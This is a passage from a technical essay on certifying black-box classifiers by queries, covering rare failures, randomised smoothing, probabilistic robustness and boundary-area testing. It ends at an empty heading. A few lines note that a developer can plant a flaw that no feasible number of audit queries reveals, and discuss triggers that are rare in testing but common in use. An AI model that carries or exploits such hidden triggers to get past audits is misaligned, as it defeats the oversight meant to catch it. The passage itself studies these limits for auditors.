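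Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the model on data sets that are exponentially large in n. This is true if k is small and the auditor wants to rule out every unstable case. But the number of test cases needed depends on the probability that a case is unstable, k/2^(n+1), not on n itself. If 2% of the corners have moved, 1% of all cases are unstable, and 299 local checks have a 95% chance of finding one in any dimension. If only one corner has moved and the inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the probability is about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so neither a test nor a hospital would realistically encounter the unstable case by chance.

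### Failures that are rare in testing and common in use

Such small probabilities are no longer reassuring if the inputs in use differ from the test inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves differently on certain inputs, called triggers, which make up a fraction a of the test distribution and a larger fraction b of the inputs in use. This can happen without malice. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

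Suppose the model is either safe or fails on the triggers, and the auditor has to estimate its average loss in use. With m random test inputs, the probability that none is a trigger is (1 − a)^m, and the test results then look the same for both models. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two, the expected error of any estimate is at least

$$\frac{bL}{4}(1-a)^m$$

where L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. It equals 1 if the model always fails on triggers and never fails otherwise.

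For example, a scan classifier might always fail on images from one make of scanner, which make up one in 100,000 of the test distribution but 20% of the scans at a new hospital. With 10,000 test scans, the auditor has about a 90% chance of seeing none of these images, and the bound is 0.2/4 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The estimate of the failure rate at the new hospital will therefore be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for one of the two models. This bound is conservative because, if the auditor sees none of these images and states any failure rate between 0 and 20%, the errors for the two models add up to 20 points, which doubles the bound to 0.09.

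Testing 10,000 scans without an error would correctly certify, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 0.03% on the test distribution. But if a scanner produces only about 1 in 100,000 scans, the auditor would need about 300,000 test scans to have a 95% chance of seeing even one image from it.

The bound applies to an auditor who doesn't know what the triggers are. If the new hospital says which scanners it uses, the auditor can collect 299 scans from the unfamiliar one and test them separately, which is a much better use of effort than testing 300,000 more scans from the old distribution. But this works only for differences that somebody has noticed. Goldwasser and colleagues, whom Srivastava cites, showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions a developer can plant a flaw that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

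### The reply: these are worst cases

These results all prove that a bad classifier exists and that testing can't exclude it, but they don't show that anyone's training method would produce it. If a failure has a probability of one in 2.1 million per scan, a hospital that processes 50,000 scans a year would see it about once in 42 years, and the radiologist's error rate would be a bigger concern. Such a failure matters only if the inputs that cause it become more common or someone produces them deliberately, as applicants for credit might.

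Deliberately triggering a rare failure is also hard for an outsider who can only submit inputs. The outsider has to search for it just as the auditor does, and a pattern of twenty particular answers is equally hard for both to guess. The risk is greater from people who planted the flaw, people who can read the classifier's parameters, and groups large enough that one member will find the flaw by chance and tell the others.

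Large-scale use has a similar effect without any ill intent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can make improbable outputs eventually certain to occur. In a system that handles a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. Ruling out that failure with the rule of three would take three billion tests.

Defenders of testing can also argue that training favours simple functions, so it should rarely produce a rule with an arbitrary exception. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds this preference in experiments on small yes-or-no functions and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. But starting the parameters with a wider spread of values makes complex functions much more likely. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that nobody has proved a connection between an individual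 model's simplicity and its accuracy on new data, and calls the debate "far from settled".

A bias toward simple functions may also protect less against rare failures than it seems to. If each extra bit in a function's description halves its probability, one particular exception with a pattern of t answers is about 2^t times less likely than no exception. But there are 2^t such patterns, so some exception could still be fairly likely. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than in their worst case.

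### How often trained models have rare failures

The best evidence comes from tasks small enough for researchers to try every input. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies transformers with a restricted design that lets researchers convert the trained network into readable Python code. One task was to state, for each number in a short list, how many times it occurs. One program got every list in its random test set right, but answered six when the list was seven copies of the number 4. The code showed that the program counted seven correctly but could not give seven as an answer, because no example in its training data had that answer.

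Lee and colleagues then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists, and it was wrong on 42. A random sample of 2,000 lists would have included none of those 42 about 78% of the time. Five models trained to sort short lists were each wrong on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs.

All 42 of the lists that failed contained some number six or seven times, which is rare in random data. When Lee and colleagues added more lists of this kind to the training data, all five retrained counting models were right on every possible list. For sorting, the same approach corrected the lists of six identical numbers, which had been the obvious failures, but raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48. Only one of about thirty further training runs produced a model with no errors. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier has fewer failures after its vendor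 fixes the reported ones.

Arithmetic models have similar failures. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a model that got sums wrong when a carry ran through many digits in a row, until the researchers added more such sums to the training data. About three in 10,000 random ten-digit problems have the longest chains of carries, so a random test of 1,000 problems has a 74% chance of containing none. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) took models that were more than 97% accurate and tested them on sums with the largest possible carries and on totals close to a multiple of 1,000. They remained generally accurate but did worse on these sums, particularly when adding three or four numbers.

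Larger models also have rare failures. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) looked for the smallest problem that a model gets wrong and found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model since replaced by newer ones, couldn't tell whether 11000 contains an even number of ones. A user could easily type a short, natural input like this without trying to cause a failure.

So trained models often have rare failures, at least on tasks with exact rules. In the small models, these failures had probabilities between about one in a thousand and one in tens of millions, far above 10⁻⁹²⁵. Many occurred where the training data were thin. An auditor who understands the task can often guess where that is, but the faulty addition checkers show that the guess will sometimes be wrong. Nobody can make a comparable count for scans, because nobody can try every image or say what the right answer would be for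 each.

When guessing fails, an auditor can try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how close each test query comes to producing the unwanted behaviour and extrapolates from the most extreme queries to the much larger number expected in use, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones by working through a series of increasingly extreme scores. Both methods depend on near misses, but a circuit with an extra gate shows none in its output, because the total at its last gate is the same as the correct circuit's until the whole pattern is present. Only the extra gate's own total rises as more of the pattern matches, so to detect a near miss an auditor would have to read the circuit's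 internals and know which gate to watch.

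## Certifying a noise-averaged version of the classifier

An auditor who can't find a classifier's rare exceptions can ask the vendor to use the classifier in a way that makes small exceptions harmless. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing the classifier with the majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the input. The auditor can then certify by sampling that no small perturbation changes the vote, in any number of dimensions. Most later work uses the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Two other groups had earlier proved weaker guarantees for the same idea.

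### From noisy copies to a certified radius

Let F be the original classifier and let η be normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr[F(x+\eta)=c]$$

To certify G at an input x, the auditor first runs F on about 100 noisy copies and notes the most frequent answer, A. The auditor then runs F on a fresh and much larger batch, typically 100,000 copies, and counts how many of them get the answer A. (Reusing the first batch would bias the count, because the auditor chose A from it.) The Clopper-Pearson method turns the count into a lower bound p on the probability that F answers A. If p is at most 1/2, the auditor certifies nothing. Otherwise G gives the answer A for every input within Euclidean distance

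$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.84 and 2 at p = 0.977. The procedure needs only query access and no labels.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The formula has to hold for every F that returns A with probability at least p when the noise is centred on x. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a vector v, so that the noise is centred on x + v. Cohen and colleagues ask which of these F would then return A least often.

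At any point w, the probability density of the moved noise divided by that of the original noise is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(w-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far w lies from x in the direction of v, and it grows with that distance. The worst F outputs A on a set that has probability p around x and as little probability as possible around x + v. This set contains the points with the lowest ratio, starting with those farthest back in the direction opposite to v and adding points until their total probability around x reaches p. These points form a half-space. Any other set with the same probability around x would replace some of them with points that have a higher ratio, so it would have more probability around x + v.

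The flat edge of this half-space lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and the attacker moves straight towards it. Afterwards, A receives a share of the votes equal to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|v\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is more than half exactly when v is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The input dimension n doesn't appear because only one direction matters. The result is also the best possible from p alone, since for any longer v there is an F with the same p for which the vote changes.

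A noise test on the original classifier gives the same distance only if the boundary is flat. Smoothing doesn't need this assumption, because few noisy copies of the input land in a thin spike of another class, so the spike can't win the vote. The certificate relies only on counting votes, so it holds wherever F's boundary is, even if random noise rarely finds a nearby part of it.

### Why more copies help so little

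Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound p satisfies p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 3.81σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. The table gives the radius for other numbers of copies in the same best case.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
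| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Using ten times as many copies makes 1 − p ten times smaller, but this adds little to the radius because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks so quickly. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a 4σ radius takes roughly 100,000 copies. Their formula gives about 218,000, and 5σ would take 24 million. Even slight disagreement among the answers affects the radius more than the number of copies does. If 1% of the 100,000 copies get a different answer, the radius drops to 2.29σ, and adding more copies with the same 1% disagreement would not raise it above 2.33σ. A much larger radius requires a larger σ, which makes the copies harder to classify.

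### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier G, at one input. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains that the procedure first turns the model into a smoothed classifier and then certifies the smoothed version. If the hospital runs the original classifier F on its scans, the certificate doesn't apply to the answers it gets. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 10,000 certificates may include up to ten false ones on average.

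Nobody can compute G exactly for a neural network, so the software in use takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input and abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by moving an input towards G's boundary, even within the certified radius. If a bank referred abstentions to a loan officer, these attacks would waste staff time. Within the certified radius, they still could not change a refusal to an approval, apart from the small chance of an error in the vote.

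The certificate also doesn't depend on the true label. In Bastounis and colleagues' fragile network, noise almost always pushes a class 1 case into the region where the network outputs 0. Smoothing would make this error-free classifier wrong on every class 1 case, usually with the largest certified radius the sample allows. To detect this, the auditor needs labelled test cases. The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that G classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If the auditor draws the inputs at random, the ordinary test-set bounds apply to this share.

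### How much accuracy smoothing costs

Most classifiers do badly on noisy images unless they were trained on them. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, argue that this makes smoothing less useful for certifying a finished classifier. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before F classifies it. The certificate still holds because the diffusion model and F together are also a classifier.

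The loss is still large. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) gives an ImageNet accuracy of 88.6% for the image classifier BEiT-large without noise. With a diffusion model in front, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report 74.4% for the smoothed version at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1. Their figures for CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per image, show how the choice of σ affects certified accuracy:

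| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds 3.20σ, the most that 10,000 copies can certify.

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each image. They prove that the certificate for the label holds out to the distance within which the choice of σ is certified to stay the same, and the error probabilities of the two certificates add. The method has some certified accuracy at every radius in the table, but a buyer who knows which radius matters may do better with a fixed σ. At radius 0.5 their best version certifies 45.3% of images, against 57.0% for σ = 0.25, and at 1.25 it certifies 17.8%, against 19.5% for σ = 0.5. It beats all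 three fixed levels of σ at radii of 1.75 and above.

Results on ImageNet have improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reached 74% and 29% at the same radii by also training the classifier on images that the diffusion model had restored badly. They used only 100 test images, so the 95% interval for the 74% is 64% to 82%.

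These averages can hide reduced robustness on hard images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that common training methods raise the average radius while making the classifier less robust on those images. A classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius, because its radius is unlimited on the images where that answer is right.

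Smoothing can also erase a class that occupies a small or narrow region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that in cone-shaped regions the certified radius falls to zero as σ increases, sooner for narrower cones. For example, a class might fill a ball of radius 6.4 in the 4,096-dimensional space of the scans. Noise has a length of about 64σ there, so once σ exceeds 0.1, most noisy copies of even the central scan fall outside the ball, and G never returns the class. With a slightly smaller σ and 100,000 copies, the certified radius at the centre is at most about 0.37, although the original boundary is 6.4 away. A hospital should therefore check G's accuracy on each disease separately, because G might never return a rare condition with an unusual appearance.

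### The limit for changes to every pixel

*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out that the noise has length σ√n, while the certified radius is at best about 4σ. The noise is about as long as the radius for the loan application, which has twenty fields, but about a hundred times as long for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

This gap matters most when the auditor cares about largest-coordinate distance. Changing every coordinate by t gives a Euclidean distance of t√n, so a Euclidean radius r covers such changes only up to r/√n. On the photograph, a Euclidean radius of 3 covers a change of about 2/255 in every pixel value. Certifying against the usual benchmark attack, which changes each value by up to 8/255, takes a Euclidean radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the photograph. With 100,000 agreeing copies, a radius of 12.2 would require a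 σ of 3.2, about three times the full range of brightness.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that for a wide class of noise distributions, the certifiable largest-coordinate distance shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as for normal noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only p, and notes that a method extracting more information from F runs 100 times slower.

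The limit is less severe if the extra dimensions come only from higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If a developer replaces each pixel with four identical ones, averaging the four halves the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ. The Euclidean radius then doubles along with √n, so the largest-coordinate distance stays the same. Real high-resolution scans also contain new detail, which the extra noise may hide.

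### Cheaper certificates

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. An auditor could certify a sample of 1,000 images in about 31 hours, so the computing time is mainly a problem for a hospital that wants a certificate with every diagnosis.

Lin and colleagues avoid most of the runs by approximating the network with a linear function near the input and sampling from the resulting distribution of answers. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, they assume the noise is small in their derivation, and noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14 on CIFAR-10. Drawing more samples from the approximation can't measure how far it is from the real network, so an auditor would need a separate bound on that error.

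Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. They train a test that needs little compute to stand in for the full certificate, and calibrate it on unlabelled inputs. In their ImageNet experiment, it accepts 56% of images at radius 0.14 with 51 runs of the network, 50 for the vote and one for the test. Full smoothing certifies 70% with 2,000 runs. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both accepted and given an answer that a perturbation has changed. It doesn't hold for each input or subgroup, and it requires that the inputs, before any perturbation, come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The test therefore suits a hospital better than a bank, whose applicants can look for cases that it gets wrong.

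Some uses need only a small radius. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) smooth the decisions of software that recognises re-uploaded images. For matching images, they certify a radius of about 0.3 with eight existing models, without retraining any of them.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness leaves the classifier as it is and weakens the property instead. The auditor chooses a distribution of perturbed inputs x′ around x, such as an even spread over a ball, and requires that

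$$\Pr[F(x')=F(x)]\ge q$$

The calculation is the same as for a test set without errors. To certify the fraction q with confidence ψ, the auditor needs m random perturbations that all leave the answer unchanged, where

$$m=\frac{\ln(1-\psi)}{\ln q}$$

For q = 0.999, m is 2,995 at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

When 2,000 noisy copies all get the original answer, the auditor can bound the share of noise that changes the answer of F, as before. The auditor can also use the same test to certify, at 95% confidence, that no perturbation shorter than 2.97σ changes the answer of G. The second certificate is the useful one if someone may be choosing the perturbation.

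An auditor with white-box access can also calculate the probability instead of estimating it. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The program computes a linear function that is never above the network's score, so the probability that this function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the score is positive. A second linear function, never below the score, gives an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart to decide whether the probability reaches q, the program picks a unit and treats its positive and negative cases separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The program adds up the bounds over all the cases and keeps splitting the case with the widest gap between its bounds.

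Wang and Tsiotras prove that this method never certifies a false claim and, given enough splits, certifies every true one. If the noise isn't normally distributed, however, computing the probabilities may require random sampling. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space instead of the units, and also get guaranteed bounds on the probability. Splitting units is usually more efficient when the input has many dimensions.

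Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, combine sampling with linear bounds. They sample perturbed inputs to estimate the range of values each unit can take, then calculate bounds as if those ranges were correct. With the number of samples from the formula above, there is confidence ψ that at most a fraction 1 − q of perturbations give values outside an estimated range. Those values could be far outside, so the method also uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to bound how far. They report certified perturbations up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, at a confidence of at least 99%.

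Some of the gain reported in this comparison may arise because sampled ranges can be far too narrow in high dimensions. For example, suppose a unit adds up all 3,072 values of a small colour image, and each value can change by up to t. The sum can change by 3,072t, but if the samples are spread evenly, the largest change among 10,000 of them will be only about 120t. An estimate based on extreme value theory would have to extrapolate the remaining 96% of the range from these samples.

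### When an input is wrong but its neighbours are right

In 2022 Robey and colleagues proposed training classifiers for probabilistic robustness. Their method penalises the classifier at a labelled input only if it misclassifies more than a fraction 1 − q of the perturbed copies. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2026), in *It Begins with a Boundary*, show that this rule can have absurd solutions. A classifier can misclassify a data point by surrounding it with a thin spike of the wrong class, yet incur no penalty because it classifies nearly all of the point's neighbours correctly.

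In high dimensions, random perturbations can miss even a wide region where the classifier is wrong. Suppose the perturbations of a scan are spread evenly over a ball in 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier is wrong everywhere within 99% of the ball's radius and right beyond it. The wrong region holds only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ball's volume, so the classifier is right on almost every random perturbation. The vote in a smoothed classifier with noise of that length would correct the mistake, but a hospital that runs the original classifier on the unperturbed scan would get the wrong diagnosis.

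An auditor can avoid this trap by also checking the answer at x itself, which takes one more query. Bungert and colleagues change the training rule in the same way, so that an input counts as a failure if the classifier gets it, or too many of its perturbed copies, wrong. The total penalty is the ordinary error rate plus the probability that an input is classified correctly but has too much of the other class around it. For smooth boundaries, they prove that the second part, divided by the size of the neighbourhood, approaches a weighted area of the decision boundary as the neighbourhood shrinks. The new rule therefore favours classifiers with less boundary near the data, but it can still fail to penalise a spike that passes close to an input without containing it.

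## Measuring the boundary's size and position: what assumptions and chosen queries buy

An auditor might want to measure the size of a trained classifier's decision boundary, because a larger boundary usually means that small disturbances to inputs change more answers. They might also want to locate the boundary so they can vouch for the classifier's answers on untested inputs. Query access helps with both tasks, but in high dimensions most useful results depend on assumptions about the classifier or its inputs.

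### Why the exact area is out of reach

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the classifier approves every input in some region A, so the decision boundary is the surface of A. A ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has n/ρ units of surface for each unit of volume, so a vendor could add tiny bubbles to A that together take up a trillionth of the cube but have as much surface as the vendor likes. With twenty input fields, bubbles of radius 10⁻¹⁵ would add an area of 20,000, whereas a flat cut through the middle of the cube has an area between 1 and 1.42. An auditor with a million queries would almost certainly miss the bubbles and give the same estimate of the boundary's area with or without them.

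One option is to assume that there are no bubbles. *Testing surface area with arbitrary accuracy* (Neeman, 2013) cites a method for regular boundaries that needs about ε^(−2n) samples, where n is the number of fields and ε is the permitted error. For twenty fields and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁴⁰ samples. If A is convex (without dents or holes), another method needs about n⁴/ε² queries, or 16 million for the same n and ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

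Neeman avoids the assumption by using property testing, in which the auditor only has to distinguish classifiers that have a property from those far from having it. Given a limit S chosen by the auditor, the test must accept A if A's boundary area is at most S. It must reject A if every region that differs from A on at most a fraction ε of the cube has boundary area at least (1 + η)S. Otherwise, either result is allowed. The bubbles no longer matter, because removing them changes only a trillionth of the cube.

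### Buffon's needle in n dimensions

In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon worked out how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel boards lands across a joint. The average number of crossings is proportional to the needle's length and to the total length of the joints. Crofton later extended this to curved lines and surfaces, so an auditor can infer a surface's area by counting crossings.

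The auditor draws a random input X and adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate to get a second input Y. The line from X to Y is the needle. (Neeman treats opposite faces of the cube as joined, so the noise can't leave it.) On average, the needle crosses the boundary √(2/π) × σ times its area. If X and Y get different answers, the needle must have crossed at least once, so

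$$\Pr[F(X)\neq F(Y)]\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma\cdot\text{area}$$

The left-hand side is the classifier's noise sensitivity. The input dimension doesn't appear on the right.

The inequality holds for every boundary, so a noise test gives a lower bound on the area. If at least 1% of pairs get different answers at σ = 0.001, the area is at least 12.5. The test doesn't give an upper bound, since bubbles can add area without changing many answers. Neeman proves that such cases are essentially the only exceptions when the noise is small. For any region A, there is a region B that differs from it on a small volume and whose area is only slightly larger than the lower bound the test gives for A.

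The proof constructs B by smoothing. B contains the inputs for which the classifier accepts more than some threshold share of noisy copies. A suitable average of B's area over thresholds is small, so at least one threshold gives a small area. B closely resembles the majority vote in randomised smoothing, except that the threshold may not be one half.

Neeman sets σ to about 1.4εη/S. If the area is S, roughly 1.1εη of the pairs cross the boundary. With ε = 1% and η = 10%, that is one pair in 900, and estimating this rate to within 10% takes on the order of 1/(η³ε), or 100,000, pairs. Neeman's written algorithm uses 7S² times as many, but the S² factor is unnecessary if the auditor only needs the area to within a percentage of its true value. An earlier analysis of essentially the same test could only guarantee an area within a factor of up to 1.27 of S, however many queries the auditor made.

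The dimension n still matters, because a reasonable limit S on the area may depend on it. The test also works for normally distributed inputs, for which *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) bounds the area for several shapes. Up to constant factors, the area is at most √(log m) for a region enclosed by m flat cuts, m for any yes-or-no combination of m cuts, and n^(1/4) for any convex region. For a small colour image, n^(1/4) is only 7.4. A network whose boundary is made of millions of flat pieces could have a far larger area.

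### Small area, many inputs nearby

An accepted classifier isn't necessarily robust. The guarantee applies to a nearby region B, but the hospital runs the original classifier, including any bubbles it has. Even without bubbles, a boundary with a small area can pass close to a large share of the inputs.

If a class fills a ball in n = 3,072 dimensions, a surrounding band with a width of 1% of the ball's radius has (1.01³⁰⁷² − 1) times the ball's volume, or about 2 × 10¹³ times. Multiplying the ball's surface area by the band's width gives only 31 times the ball's volume. This approximation is accurate only if the width is much smaller than the radius divided by n.

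Burfitt and colleagues measure the boundary's size by estimating the volume of such a narrow band around it. A formula that Weyl published in 1939 gives the volume of a band around a surface in terms of the surface's area and curvature, and for a sufficiently narrow band the volume is proportional to the area. They draw random points, use the gradient to search within a small distance of each for a point the classifier labels differently, and take the share of successful searches as their estimate of the band's volume. They propose doing this in the whole input space, near the training data, and near the part of the boundary between the training classes. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied by task.

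An auditor can use this method to certify that a boundary is large but not that it is small, because a failed search doesn't rule out a nearby boundary. Burfitt and colleagues also found that the search often stopped working far from the data because the gradient was too close to zero.

### Testing the inputs as well as the classifier

In Neeman's guarantee, the "small fraction" is measured under the assumed distribution. If real scans occupy only a tiny part of the cube, the classifier could differ from B on every scan and still pass. Checking the assumption directly is impractical in high dimensions. For example, with n yes-or-no fields, testing whether all combinations are equally likely requires exponentially many samples in n.

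*Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lets the test abstain instead. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the test must accept or reject. If they don't, it may abstain, but it must rarely give a wrong result. Most of the paper's tests run the same procedure on two sets of inputs, one from the bank's log and one that the auditor generates from the assumed distribution. The auditor abstains if the procedure accepts at clearly different rates on the two sets. This can take much less work than checking the distribution, because only departures that could change the result matter.

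With a single numerical field, the boundary's size is the number of points where the classifier's answer changes. To test whether a classifier approves at most k separate ranges, Chen and colleagues need about 1/ε⁴ samples and queries, however large k is. A test that must be right for every distribution needs at least on the order of √k. Their result for boundary size covers only this one-dimensional case.

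Other properties are harder to test in this way. Suppose a bank words n yes-or-no questions so that yes always counts in the applicant's favour. It might then require that changing an answer from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, about √n queries are enough to test this. A test that may abstain needs at least 2^(cn^(1/4)) queries or samples, for some constant c, if the auditor has to choose the queries in advance. Detecting that the assumption has failed can therefore take a very large number of queries or samples.

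### Repairing the boundary instead of measuring it

For a buyer who fears attacks, the relevant measure of size is the share of real inputs within a distance r of the boundary. In the workshop talk *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that buys a loan classifier and wants to know whether it is safe to deploy. They argue that this share is hard to test. For example, the vendor may have hidden a small region with the opposite answer near each likely input. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius r/2 fills 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the ball of radius r around an input, so random queries won't find a hidden region of that size.

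They therefore change the task. According to the abstract in the programme of STOC (2026), a conference on the theory of computing, the algorithm can query the classifier and draw inputs from the real distribution. It must either reject the classifier as too risky or return a repaired version that is robust and gives nearly the same answers. It must accept any classifier from an agreed class, such as those with a small boundary. For that class, the abstract describes an essentially optimal limit on accuracy, which depends on the size of the boundary. If the boundary is also smooth, the repaired classifier can agree with the original as closely as the bank wants.

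Lange and colleagues, who list the full paper as a manuscript in preparation, add that if the original boundary is supposed to be at least R from most inputs, the repaired classifier is robust only to about R/√n. Without assumptions about the distribution, this loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. Randomised smoothing has a similar loss, because noise short enough to stay within R gives a certified radius of only a few times R/√n. For a small colour image, a distance of 5.5 would shrink to about 0.1. The loss is much smaller for the loan application, where √n is only 4.5.

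### How many queries a known slope requires

To find out where the boundary runs, it helps to know how fast the classifier's score can change. Suppose the classifier approves an input when its score f(x) is positive, and the score has a slope of at most L:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the sign of a score determines the classifier's answer, the score's slope is at most L, and a query at x returns a score of v, then every input within |v|/L of x gets the same answer. This certificate takes one query in any number of dimensions, but the auditor needs to see the score as well as the answer. Randomised smoothing produces such a score by design. If p is the exact share of noisy copies that get the answer A, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a slope of at most 1/σ. This gives another way to derive the certified radius.

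To certify a whole cube with sides of length 1, the auditor can divide each axis into k equal parts and query the centre of each of the kⁿ small cubes. The corners of a small cube are farthest from its centre, at a distance of √n/(2k). If every query returns a score of at least γ, the answer is the same throughout the cube as long as L√n/(2k) is less than γ. The number of queries must therefore exceed

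$$\left(\frac{L\sqrt n}{2\gamma}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the loan application needs five points per axis, or 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) queries. The 4,096-pixel scan needs 65 points per axis, or 65⁴⁰⁹⁶ queries, a number with 7,426 digits. If the boundary runs through the cube, scores near it will be below γ, so the auditor can't certify a strip on either side of it.

A better arrangement of queries can't avoid the exponential growth. The score could equal γ everywhere except in one dip, where it falls with slope L until it is just below zero. The dip's radius need only be slightly more than γ/L, and any query outside it returns γ. The auditor must therefore have a query within about γ/L of every point in the cube. In twenty dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the auditor needs at least 40 million queries. For the scan, the minimum is about 10⁶¹⁰⁹. Choosing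 each query after seeing the previous scores doesn't help, because every score is γ until a query hits the dip.

Assuming a single slope for the whole space is also crude, since a score that closely follows a yes-or-no rule has to rise steeply at the boundary. Lange and colleagues avoid this by training a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate, a, and using Q(x, 0) as the classifier's score. Training pushes the slope in x to be no greater than the rate at which Q rises with a. If this holds exactly, moving x by a distance r can't change the score by more than changing a by r would, so every score within r of x lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). If the cut-off for approval lies outside this interval, the classifier gives the same answer at every point within r of x.

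In practice the condition holds only approximately, so the published method smooths the polynomial, widens the interval slightly, and allows for a small set of inputs where the certificate fails. An auditor can also use the method to replace an untrusted classifier, by labeling fresh inputs with that classifier and training the polynomial on them. The share of inputs within r of the new boundary is then at most a constant times Kr, where K measures the boundary size of the rules the method is compared against. This bound holds even if the original classifier has many hidden islands.

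But the method assumes normally distributed inputs, and its running time grows roughly as n raised to the power (K/ε)². With K = 1, an excess error of ε = 10% and n = 20 fields, it would take 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result is important for theory, but no bank could use the method as it stands.

### Locating a smooth boundary

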